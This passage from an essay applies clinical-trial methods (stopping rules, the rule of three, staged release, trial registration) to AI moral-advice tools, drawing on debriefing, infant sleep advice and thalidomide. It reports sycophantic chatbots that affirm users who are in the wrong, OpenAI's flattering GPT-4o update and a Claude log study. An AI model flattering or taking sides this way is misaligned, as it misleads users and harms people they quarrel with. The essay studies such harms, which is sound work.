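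The evidence of harm is also less secure than it first appears. McCord compared many outcomes, and some would have differed by chance. Welsh and colleagues cite a finding that the comparison boys were slightly better off on 19 of 20 measures before the programme began. The same team traced deaths up to 2017 and found no clear difference between the groups. By then 88% of the men had died, so the total number of deaths could not have differed by much, and it is more informative to compare how early they died. At any given age, the treated men died at 1.18 times the rate of the others, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.41, which is compatible with a moderate harm or with none. Still, years of kind and expensive attention produced no measurable benefit, though most of the men who received it believed that it had helped.

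### Debriefing after a trauma

In the 1980s, employers and emergency services began offering "psychological debriefing" to people who had just been through something terrible. Typically, a counsellor asks the person to go over the facts of the event, then their thoughts and emotional reactions. The counsellor explains that such reactions are normal and helps the person plan ahead. Train drivers had these sessions after people jumped in front of their trains, and so did jurors after disturbing murder trials. Debriefing was compulsory for some British police officers and for bank staff in Britain and Australia.

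*Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) found 15 trials of single-session debriefing, which supporters had defended by pointing to its popularity. None of the trials showed that debriefing significantly reduced symptoms of trauma compared with no debriefing. One trial, among people with burns, checked for PTSD after 13 months and found that the odds of having it were 2.51 times as high in the debriefed group (95% interval from 1.24 to 5.09). If 10 in 100 people would have had PTSD without debriefing, about 22 in 100 would have it with debriefing.

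Another trial followed people for three years after road accidents. Among those with severe symptoms at the start, patients who were debriefed did worse than those who were not. Debriefing made no difference among those with mild symptoms. A harm confined to the most distressed people, who are also the most likely to accept help, is easy to miss in an average.

Both trials have weaknesses. In the burns trial, the debriefed patients had worse burns to begin with, although adjusting for their initial distress did not change the result. The road accident trial had only 61 people left after three years. The harm is therefore possible but not certain. Rose and colleagues found no sign of a benefit, so they concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop. They suggest that one session may make people relive the event without giving the distress time to fade, or may teach them to expect symptoms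 they would not otherwise have had. Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder*, found some benefits from offering more sessions, but the evidence was too weak to recommend them for everyone who has been through a trauma.

Many people with early symptoms of PTSD recover without treatment, most of them within a year, so it is easy to see why people believed in debriefing. A train driver who felt terrible in March, had a debriefing and felt better by June would naturally give the counsellor some of the credit. A daughter who consults a chatbot in the worst week of a decision and feels calmer a month later could make the same mistake by crediting the chatbot.

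### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is the best-studied way an AI deliberation aid might do harm. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) compared replies from 11 models with replies from people. The models affirmed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than the people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose only posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

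The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, people imagined being in one of four disputes from the forum, again on the side that readers had judged wrong. They read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. Those who read the affirming reply felt 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% more in the other. They were also 28% and 21% less willing, respectively, to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

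In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it in a live chat with a sycophantic or a critical model. The effects were smaller. People who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends (differences of 1.0 and 0.5 points on seven-point scales). They also trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

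People who believed a human had written the reply were no more affected by it than people who believed it came from an AI, though they trusted it more. Making the reply sound less warm and human did not reduce its influence either, so a warning label or a more neutral tone would probably not protect users.

None of the experiments included a neutral adviser, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The experiments therefore compared affirmation with criticism, and part of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. This matters most for the live chats, because nobody had judged who was right in those conflicts, and some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been correct.

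Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions, and did not check whether anyone made up with the other person in their dispute. Their closest measure of behaviour was the messages participants wrote to that person. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Writing an apology for a study is easier than delivering one, and the students in the meat experiments often did not eat what they had planned to.

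Newer models have overtaken some of those in the study, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, so the 49% figure may not describe the chatbots people use now. The experiments on people should stay relevant for longer because they test how a flattering reply affects its reader, whichever model wrote it.

### Why satisfaction is not a safety measure

Users' satisfaction is weak evidence that an aid helped them, and even weaker evidence that nobody came to harm. McCord could not ask the men who had died before 35 what they thought of their counsellors. In the debriefing trials, people who were debriefed had nearly twice the odds of dropping out as those who were not, and a survey at the end would have missed the dropouts.

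Sycophantic replies can both satisfy users and cause harm. If a company tests two versions of a chatbot that differ mainly in how readily they take the user's side, and releases the one that users rate more highly, it will release the more harmful one. Users' ratings also leave out harm to other people, such as someone who is never given an apology. Cheng and colleagues think that training models on users' ratings has probably already made them more sycophantic, and in 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much.

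Complaints are more useful than praise for finding harm. If several daughters report that an aid frightened them or pressed them to decide, researchers should read those conversations. Some will have been good conversations, since it can be unpleasant to hear the case against something one wants to do. Researchers should keep looking for harm even when ratings are high.

### Confidence and dependence

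An aid can raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. In the dementia trial, researchers could ask families factual questions about care and how confident they are in each answer. Suppose families with the booklet are 70% confident on average and answer 60% of the questions correctly, while families with the aid are 90% confident and answer 65% correctly. The families with the aid know slightly more, but their confidence exceeds their accuracy by 25 points instead of 10, so they may be less likely to check a mistaken belief before acting on it.

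Family disagreements let researchers test for overconfidence without knowing the right answer to a moral question. Suppose the daughter thinks her father ought to move now, her brother thinks he ought to stay, and each discusses it separately with the aid. At most one of them can be right, so their confidence should total no more than 100%. If both come away 80% sure, the total is 160%, and at least one is overconfident. Researchers could compare the average total in families that used the aid with the average in families that got the booklet. Someone who thinks the right answer depends on each person's own values could reject this test. Even so, an aid that convinces both sides they are right is unlikely to be helping the family.

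Dependence is harder to recognise because people also go back to a good adviser, so frequent use is not a harm in itself. It would be more worrying if people could no longer decide without the aid or had stopped talking to anyone else. Researchers could switch the aid off for a randomly chosen fortnight for each family and see whether people put off decisions, became distressed or simply rang a friend. They could also ask everyone, at the start and after a year, whom they had consulted about their last difficult decision. If the daughter no longer discusses her father with her brother, the family has lost something even if the aid's advice is excellent.

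### Losing the skill of moral judgment

Moral deskilling would probably take longer to appear. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, compare it to the way people who constantly use satellite navigation lose some of their sense of direction. If an aid settles hard questions for its users, they get less practice at noticing what matters in a situation and weighing it. Someone who can no longer read a map may have gained a more useful skill in exchange, but Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue that nothing makes up for losing the ability to judge morally, because it is part of being human.

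They distinguish two ways of learning from someone else, deference and inspiration. If Sonja believes it is raining because Rahij tells her so, she is deferring to him. Her belief depends on him, and she would have reason to doubt it if he turned out to be unreliable. If he points to the window instead, she learns the same fact by seeing the rain herself, which is inspiration. Inspiration can even come from someone who doesn't mean what he says. In another example, Rahij jokes that Sonja has got the statistics in her new paper wrong, and she thinks back and realises that she has.

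This partly avoids the credentials problem, because an aid can inspire people without being a moral expert. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai therefore prefer Socratic questioners to aids that issue recommendations. A Socratic questioner might ask the daughter what frightens her father about a care home.

Their case for deskilling is less complete than their case for inspiration. They point out that people who lose access to an aid that only gives answers will go back to judging as they did before. Those people would have failed to improve, but deskilling means ending up worse. They also define moral improvement by people's motives, so by their definition a daughter who follows good advice without understanding it has not improved, though her father may be much safer. An aid that only asks her questions also can't teach her who qualifies for paid help at home. They acknowledge that people can learn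 things by deference that they could never check for themselves. It might be more sensible for an aid to state the facts and ask questions only about what she should do about them.

Researchers could test for deskilling by giving participants an unaided new case from the proposed outcome set at the start and another a year later. They would compare families assigned to an aid that recommends, an aid that asks questions, or the booklet. The figures below are invented and show the share of the important facts and people that participants noticed.

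| Group | At the start | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Booklet | 50% | 58% |
| Aid that recommends | 50% | 50% |
| Aid that asks questions | 50% | 62% |

A before-and-after study of the recommending aid would find no change, which might suggest that the aid was safe. The booklet group shows that people usually learn from making a hard decision themselves, and that users of the recommending aid missed out on this learning. The effect could be larger for young people, who have more to learn. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported having serious conversations with an AI instead of with people. A trial that enrolled only middle-aged daughters would reveal little about the effect on teenagers.

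### People who never joined the trial

The daughter can consent to a trial for herself, but the aid may do the most harm to someone else. In the sycophancy experiments, that would be the other person in the quarrel, who was not asked to consent.

Researchers could recruit pairs of friends or partners who have recently fallen out and both agree to take part. They would choose one member of each pair at random and have that person discuss the quarrel, or something else, with a chatbot. Two weeks later they would ask the other member whether they had received an apology and whether it had helped. This would measure repair directly, using reports from people the chatbot could not have flattered because they never talked to it. The main drawback is that pairs willing to join a study together are probably more likely than most to make up anyway.

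The design would not work for the pharmacist, because contacting the colleague would reveal the secret. Researchers could instead offer an aid to staff at randomly chosen hospitals and compare medication errors and staff grievances there with those at other hospitals. Such records are crude and the trial would need many hospitals, but nobody would have to identify the colleague.

For the father, researchers could combine interviews with hospital records. They should keep his results separate from his daughter's, because an aid might greatly reduce daughters' distress by reassuring them about moving parents who want to stay at home.

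Some losses to third parties do not count against the aid. If the pharmacist's colleague had been putting patients in danger, a good conversation might well lead to the colleague losing the job. Judges would need to record what happened to the colleague and check whether the pharmacist had the facts right and had considered the colleague's side. They may still disagree about whether the result was fair. But if the people who lose out are regularly those whom users forgot to consider, that is evidence against the aid on almost any moral view.

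### When to stop a trial

A stopping rule, written before a trial begins, defines which results would end it early. An independent committee usually applies the rule. It reviews each group's results during the trial and keeps them from the researchers, who might otherwise treat the groups differently.

Looking often creates a statistical problem. If an aid has no effect and the committee applies the usual 5% test at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. The committee therefore needs a stricter threshold. One common rule, from the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, requires the difference between the groups at look k of five to exceed

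2.04 × √(5 ÷ k)

standard errors. This is 4.56 standard errors at the first look and 2.04 at the last, so only an overwhelming early result can end the trial.

Suppose the committee for the dementia trial looks at the results after every 500 of the 2,500 families, and that about 20% of parents have an emergency hospital admission within three months. To stop the trial, the admission rates would have to differ by about 16 percentage points at the first look, but only about 3 points at the last.

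Such caution makes sense for benefits, since early benefits may fade and a trial that stops at a high point will exaggerate them. Committees often accept weaker evidence of harm. Families who lose the aid can still have the booklet, so a false alarm would do them little harm. If the committee required 2.41 standard errors at every look, it could stop the trial at the first look when admissions were about 9 points higher with the aid. Over all five looks, it would wrongly judge a harmless aid to be harmful about one time in forty. Researchers should act on some events without waiting for statistics. For example, if the aid advises a family to stop the father's medication, they should suspend the aid that day.

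The committee also has to decide which harms can stop the trial. Emergency admissions and severe distress are reasonable choices because families with very different values would want to prevent them. A shift in what daughters think they owe their parents is a poor choice because the committee's members would disagree about whether it was a harm. At least one member should represent the parents, who did not choose to use the aid.

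No stopping rule would have ended the Cambridge-Somerville programme, because researchers found nothing alarming even three and eleven years after it finished. Researchers can only detect slow harms if they ask at the start for permission to follow people's records for many years. The comparison will also get weaker as families in the booklet group start using chatbots. After ten years, the trial would mostly compare people who started early with people who started later, and would probably understate any harm.

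Ending a trial also protects people less than it does in medicine. Patients stopped taking the two heart drugs when researchers stopped supplying them, but a family can still use the same model on a phone after its trial ends. The researchers therefore need to tell both the family and the model's maker what they found.

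## When to widen use and how to watch for rare harms

In the 1955 edition of *Baby and Child Care*, the American paediatrician Benjamin Spock told parents to put babies to sleep on their backs. In the 1956 edition he recommended the front, because he thought that a baby on its back was more likely to choke if it vomited, and might flatten one side of its head by always turning towards the middle of the room. He concluded that it was "preferable to accustom a baby to sleeping on his stomach". Testing Treatments' *Advice on babies' sleeping position* quotes this line to show that advice can kill people just as drugs can. Nobody had tested Spock's advice, but hospitals and millions of parents adopted it.

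*Premature scaling* means spreading an intervention to many people before anyone knows its benefits and harms. An AI deliberation aid can spread much faster than a book, and a trial of a few thousand families can miss rare harms.

### What the sleeping advice cost

Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death, is when an apparently healthy baby dies and nobody can explain why, even after an autopsy. In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) compared the advice in 83 baby-care books and pamphlets with what researchers could have known when each came out.

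An early warning came in 1944, when a New York pathologist noticed that two-thirds of the babies who seemed to have suffocated were lying face down, which was not how most babies slept at the time. A short campaign against front sleeping followed. The next year a paediatrician covered babies' faces with blankets and a rubber sheet, found that their oxygen fell only under the rubber sheet, and rejected the suffocation theory. He also objected that the theory made parents feel guilty.

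By 1970 two studies had compared babies who died of SIDS with healthy babies from the same areas. Combined, their results show that the odds of SIDS were 2.93 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs (95% interval from 1.15 to 7.47). But nobody combined them at the time or published another such study until 1986. In the meantime, one researcher reported that 85% of the SIDS babies in a large American study had been found on their fronts, and said that this was much the same as for other babies, but gave no figures for them.

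The last book to favour front sleeping came out in 1988. Britain launched its "Back to Sleep" campaign in 1991, and American paediatricians first advised against front sleeping in 1992, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians. SIDS then fell by 50–70% in many countries. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that England and Wales had 11,000 extra deaths between 1974 and 1991, and that the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia had at least 50,000. They call the figure for England and Wales crude because they assumed that the death rate would otherwise have been the same as it was just after the campaign.

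Saying that doctors should have changed the advice in 1970 may be too harsh. There were only two studies, and when Gilbert and colleagues compared front sleeping with all other positions, the result stayed inconclusive until 1986. The sixteen years in which researchers published nothing more on the question are harder to excuse. Reversing the advice has also been slow. Priyadarshi, Balachander and Sankar (2022), in *Effect of sleep position in term healthy newborns*, note that how closely parents follow the advice to put babies to sleep on their backs still varies around the world.

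The popularity of the advice also helped hide the harm. Front sleeping raised the odds of SIDS roughly threefold in studies from before the advice changed, and nearly sevenfold in later studies. Gilbert and colleagues think the main reason is a "healthy adopter" effect, in which families whose babies were already at low risk were the most likely to follow official advice. When the advice was to put babies to sleep on their fronts, the babies who slept that way had other advantages that partly offset the danger.

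Deliberation aids could easily have the same problem. If the people who adopt an aid early are careful and well informed, they may make fewer mistakes than everyone else even if the aid slightly worsens their judgment. A company that compared its users with non-users would then find a benefit that did not exist.

### Thalidomide and the reporting schemes

Doctors recognised the harm from thalidomide much sooner. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for sleeplessness and morning sickness. In December 1961 the *Lancet* printed a letter from William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney. He wrote that about 1.5% of all babies have congenital abnormalities, but that he was seeing multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. He asked whether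 other readers had seen the same. The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz had already raised the alarm, and Grünenthal had withdrawn the drug in Germany a few weeks earlier. By then it had harmed about 10,000 children, many of whom had shortened or missing limbs.

The United States had few cases because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better safety data and never approved thalidomide. In 1962 Congress passed a law that required companies to show in well-controlled studies that a new drug worked before they could sell it. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so this rule alone would not have stopped it. Britain set up a committee to review the safety of new drugs and, in 1964, the Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors report suspected side effects. Modern *post-release surveillance*, the organised search for harms after a product is in general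 use, grew out of these schemes.

Voluntary reports exposed the harm from thalidomide, as McBride's letter shows, because the injuries were unusual. An obstetrician who saw three babies with missing limbs in a few months knew that something was wrong. But SIDS also occurred in babies who didn't sleep on their fronts, and front sleeping only made it more common, so no single doctor could have noticed the effect.

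Most harm from moral advice would probably look like something that often happens anyway. Suppose a daughter and her brother stop speaking after she talks to a chatbot about moving their father into a care home. Families often fall out over care homes, so nobody would think to report the chatbot. A reporting scheme would be better at picking up bizarre events, such as an aid telling a family to stop a parent's medication.

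### Reports without a count of users

Even when people do report harms, it is hard to compare aids by the number of reports without knowing how many people use each one. Suppose a scheme receives 40 reports of family breakdown involving Aid A, which has 8 million users, and 10 involving Aid B, which has 500,000. Aid B has the higher rate, with 20 reports per million users compared with 5 per million for Aid A.

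Those are rates of reporting, which may be quite different from the rates of harm. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that typically about 94% of drug side effects went unreported. The share that gets reported also changes, since a newspaper story can bring in a hundred reports in a week without any change in the product.

Reports are most useful for raising a suspicion and showing how the harm came about. Researchers can then check the suspicion with better data. A reporting scheme for deliberation aids should also accept reports from people who never used the aid. A daughter whom a chatbot has flattered into a bad decision may not realize anything went wrong, but her brother or the care home staff might.

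Users are hard to count. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT in 2026. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that, according to the company, it may count someone with several accounts or devices more than once. If there are fewer people than reported, the same number of harmed users means a higher rate of harm.

### No harm among 2,000 users

Suppose 2,000 people have used an aid, researchers have followed all of them, and nobody has come to serious harm. Some risk could still remain, and a simple calculation shows how much.

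If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing no harm among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 2,000 users, the limit is 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%.

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News. If, for illustration, 1% of them use it for serious moral questions, that is 9 million people. If 0.15% of those were seriously harmed, that would be 13,500 people. With 1.2 billion users, the same assumptions give 18,000 harmed out of 12 million. The possible harm grew by a third in a few months, but the evidence of safety still came from the same 2,000 people.

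| Users followed, none harmed | Highest plausible rate of harm | People harmed at that rate among 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 120,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 18,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,200 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 120 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But the limits could also be too low, because the rule assumes that researchers would notice every serious harm. If they would notice only half, the limit for 2,000 users doubles to 0.3%.

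The rule also assumes that later users will resemble the people researchers followed. *Who's in Charge?* reports signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 Claude conversations. If users of the aid were similar, about seven of the 2,000 would be in that state. Even if none of those seven were harmed, the rate of harm among people like them could be as high as 35%.

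Some misfortunes, such as family breakdowns, also happen without the aid. Researchers can't expect to see none, so they need a comparison group, and for rare events it has to be very large. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people would break with a close relative within a few months anyway, and the aid doubles that to 2 in 1,000. Researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, by the sample-size formula used earlier for the dementia trial. Studies of infant sleep face the same problem. *Obstructive sleep apnea is position dependent in young infants* estimates that a study would need more than 7,600 infants to detect the danger of front sleeping, and more than 76,000 to detect the much smaller danger of side sleeping.

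No developer will run a trial that large before releasing a chatbot, so the rarest harms will show up only after release, if at all.

### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

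The update added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked harmless on its own, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests looked good, but none of those that could affect a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

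An A/B test is usually a randomised trial, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can run a very large one in days. OpenAI's problem was the outcome measure. It could run the same kind of test but ask a random sample of users, two weeks after a conversation about a quarrel, whether they had made up with the other person. The sycophancy experiments suggest that fewer users of a flattering model would say yes.

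The company said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the problems are hard to quantify and the A/B tests look good. It also plans to let volunteers try a model early in some cases. That should help, although people who volunteer to test software may differ a lot from a daughter up at midnight worrying about her father.

OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, whereas the advice on infant sleep took decades to reverse. But the update was easy to catch because the flattery was blatant. If an update had made the model slightly more inclined to favour loyalty over honesty, the pharmacist would have received slightly different advice and nobody would have noticed. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its statements how many people acted on what the faulty model told them.

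### Searching conversation logs

Companies can look for subtler problems in their conversation records. The largest published search of this kind, *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, covers 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations and the researchers saw only summaries of groups of them. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then graded the rest, from none to severe, for the risk that users would form false beliefs, hand their moral judgments over to the AI, or hand over their personal decisions and actions.

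The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The other two were rarer but still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. These averages depend heavily on what people use the product for. About 40% of the conversations were about software, and fewer than 1% of those carried a moderate or severe risk of any kind, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if its advice about relationships didn't improve.

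The researchers examined 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe "value judgment distortion potential", their term for users handing moral judgments over to the AI. Users almost always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions like "am I wrong", and rarely pushed back on the answer. Most often the AI judged somebody else's character, calling partners toxic or narcissistic, and in some conversations it divided the blame for a dispute into percentages.

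The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and often to have acted on it. In 0.018%, they had done something inconsistent with their values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment.

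The rule of three does not show that such distortion happens to at most 2 people in a million, because the method could detect it only if users recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. People whose values have shifted without their noticing would never do that, and the researchers say that their failure to find cases does not mean there were none.

Grading errors also matter more when what's being counted is rare. The larger model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations. If the model had graded 1 in 2,000 non-severe conversations as severe, about 750 of the 1,140 would be false alarms. This error rate is hypothetical, but even a good grader could make mistakes that often.

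The researchers also studied older conversations that users had chosen to rate. The share with a moderate or severe risk seems to have risen between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, though this could reflect a change in who leaves ratings. Users gave these riskier conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average, so training on the feedback signal that contributed to OpenAI's trouble would have reinforced them.

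Companies can't reliably estimate how often harm follows these conversations from logs and voluntary reports alone, because logs seldom show what happened afterwards and reports don't show how many people had the same conversation safely. To learn both, companies could invite a random sample of users, some from flagged conversations and some from ordinary ones, to an interview a month later. With the user's permission, the interviewer could also talk to the other person involved.

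### Harms that appear only in populations

Researchers could interview every user and still miss some harms. Suppose 10,000 families ask whether a parent with some savings qualifies for paid help at home. If each family asks a different adviser and 5% of advisers get it wrong, about 500 families will be misled. If a relative in one of those families checks with another adviser, they will usually get the right answer, and the disagreement will expose the mistake.

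Suppose all of them ask the same model, which is wrong on 5% of such questions. On this question it will mislead either all 10,000 families or none. The average number misled is still 500, but the brother's second opinion is now worthless, because it comes from the same model and would repeat any mistake. Spock's book had the same effect on parents who consulted their neighbours. The one advantage is that the developer can correct a shared error for everybody at once.

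Moral views may also become more alike. Suppose a person's view on some question is x, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model leans towards m. If a conversation moves everyone a fraction w of the way towards the model, the new view is

x′ = (1 − w)x + wm,

and the spread of views, measured by the standard deviation, shrinks by the same fraction w. With w = 0.2, a standard deviation of 25 points becomes 20. If the model's view happens to match the public's average, that average doesn't move at all. A trial that compared only the average views of two groups would find no effect, so researchers should compare the spread as well.

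There is some evidence for each part of this process. Lyu and colleagues found that a model can draw people towards its own moral outlook, and Teng and colleagues' chatbot brought strict and lenient judgments closer together. Different models also tend to give similar answers. When Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, nearly all the answers were variations on time as a river or time as a weaver. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), stories that people wrote with ideas from an AI were rated as more creative but were more like one another.

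That experiment was about fiction, and nobody seems to have shown yet that chatbots have narrowed the moral views of a whole population. They could also have the opposite effect, because a sycophantic chatbot repeats each user's opinion back with added confidence, which would keep people's views apart or drive them further apart.

Whether narrowing the range of moral views would be bad depends on which views disappear. Few people would regret losing the belief that it is fine to hit children. But people who turn out to be right about a moral question often start as a small, unpopular minority, and Mill's reasons for listening to opponents apply especially to them.

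Researchers could detect a narrowing of moral views by regularly surveying people in areas that receive an aid at different, randomly chosen times. They should start soon, because there will be no areas left to compare once nearly everyone uses similar models.

### Widening use in stages

A new drug is normally tested in phases, so that more people are put at risk only as the evidence grows. In phase 1, researchers give it to a few dozen people to check its safety and find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, a few hundred patients try it to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 is a large randomised trial, and phase 4 is surveillance after approval.

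The table applies the same approach to an aid for families deciding where a parent with dementia should live. The numbers are proposals.

| Stage | Who uses the aid | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised use | 50 families, with a dementia nurse reading every conversation | The developers have fixed every serious error the nurse found, and the last 20 families met none |
| Small trial | 300 families, half with a booklet | Fewer false beliefs than with the booklet, and no sign that the aid makes relatives on both sides surer they are right |
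| Main trial | 2,500 families, half with a booklet | Fewer mistaken decisions, and parents no worse off |
| Limited release | 30,000 families in randomly chosen areas, all followed for a year | The rate of serious harm due to the aid is below 1 in 10,000 |
| General release | Anyone | To stay in use: regular log searches, open reporting and a yearly test of how users reason without the aid |

Limited release has no exact counterpart among the drug phases, but it is needed because the main trial is too small to rule out rare harms. Only 1,250 families use the aid in that trial, so by the rule of three, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 0.24% even if none of them were seriously harmed. Confirming that the rate meets the target of 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 families with no serious harm, or about 47,000 with one case.

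The conditions should be public before each stage begins. OpenAI's decision in April 2025 shows how tempting it is to discount a warning when the other results are good and the product is ready. An outside committee, like those that can stop a clinical trial, would find it easier than the developer to enforce the conditions.

The biggest difference from drugs is that a model changes after approval. Restarting the trials for every update would keep any aid from ever reaching general release, but ignoring updates would make the earlier trials meaningless. A reasonable compromise is to have each new version answer a stored set of several hundred past cases. If its facts or recommendations differ noticeably from the old version's, it should go back to the small trial. Otherwise, a random 1% of users could get it for a month while researchers compare those users' errors and quarrels, as well as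 their ratings, with everyone else's.

### The case against waiting

The main objection to this is that people are already getting untested moral advice. The pharmacist used a chatbot without waiting for a trial. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to a degree it had not seen a year earlier. If a careful team holds back its dementia aid for three years, most families will spend those years asking a general chatbot that has passed none of the stages. A rule that applied only to purpose-built aids would keep the better-tested products from people while leaving general chatbots unrestricted.

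Medicine has had a similar argument. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell complained of a "drug lag" because stricter American rules kept useful medicines from patients who could have had them in Britain. Nobody can point to a particular patient and say that an unapproved drug would have saved them, so regulators tend to hear much more about the harm from approving a bad drug than about the harm from delaying a good one.

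A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the chance that the aid is better than what people use now, b the good it does each month if so, and h the harm it does each month if not. A trial takes m months. If a harmful aid goes out untested, it stays in use for r months before someone detects the problem and withdraws it. Releasing the aid at once is better, on average, if

p × m × b > (1 − p) × r × h.

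Suppose there is a 70% chance that the aid is better, the trial takes 18 months, and the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit. Releasing the aid immediately is then better than waiting for the trial if a harmful aid would be withdrawn within 42 months. If the harm would be three times as large as the benefit, a harmful aid would have to be withdrawn within 14 months.

Good surveillance can therefore partly replace waiting, because it makes r smaller. r was four days for the flattering version of GPT-4o and about 35 years for front sleeping. Factual errors and blatant sycophancy are probably closer to the GPT-4o case, so an aid that had passed the small trial could reasonably be released early with close monitoring. Moral deskilling and a slow drift in values are closer to front sleeping, and withdrawing the aid might not undo them, so for those harms monitoring after release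 is a much weaker substitute for waiting.

Supporters of early release also argue that trust tends to last. People may settle on one adviser over the next few years and stay with it, so a hospital or public body that offered an honest aid now could win their trust before a company with a more flattering product does. Public broadcasters and libraries gained some of their standing by being early. But Spock's mistake spread so far largely because people trusted him. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, a model's record made no difference to how much it persuaded people, so an institution that earned trust with a good aid could keep that trust after the aid got worse.

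I think the standard of evidence for widening an aid's use should depend on who is responsible for spreading it. A developer that lets people try an aid, and tells them what is still unknown, is offering an alternative to the chatbots they already use. A hospital that tells all its staff to consult the aid before reporting a colleague should wait for the main trial, because it is acting more like the maternity wards that laid babies on their fronts, which parents then copied at home.

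## Combining studies and grading certainty

Suppose the main trial of the dementia aid finds that families who used it made fewer mistaken decisions than families with the booklet. A hospital that recommended the aid would still be relying on one trial. In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis followed up 45 heavily cited medical studies that had each reported an effective treatment. Later research had contradicted seven of them and found weaker effects for another seven.

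Chance alone can cause many such failures. Suppose researchers test 100 aids, of which only 10 reduce mistakes. Trials with 80% power will detect 8 of them. With the usual 5% test, about 2 of the 90 useless aids will also seem to help, so roughly one favourable result in five is false. If the trials are small and have only 20% power, they will detect 2 useful aids and still pick out about 2 useless ones. A second good trial of each promising aid would eliminate nearly all the false results, provided its findings are made known even if they show no benefit.

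### Registering trials in advance

In 1980 British researchers tested lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, on about 100 heart attack patients. Nine people on the drug died, compared with one on placebo. The researchers attributed the difference to chance. The manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results did not appear in a journal until 1993. By then the larger trial of encainide and flecainide had revealed the same danger.

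A trial register is a public database where researchers describe a trial, including its main outcome, before anyone joins. The American register opened in 2000, and in 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish new trials that researchers had not registered. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart trials funded by one American government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a benefit on the main outcome, but only 2 of the 25 published later did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary care had also improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to show.

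Trial registries are less useful in fields where few researchers register their studies. Bell and colleagues searched them for unfinished or unpublished studies of ethics consultation and found none. Some psychologists register their experiments on AI advice, but companies don't normally register A/B tests. If a company ran ten tests of how its chatbot affects users' quarrels and published only the best result, outsiders couldn't tell that the other nine existed.

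### Reporting checklists

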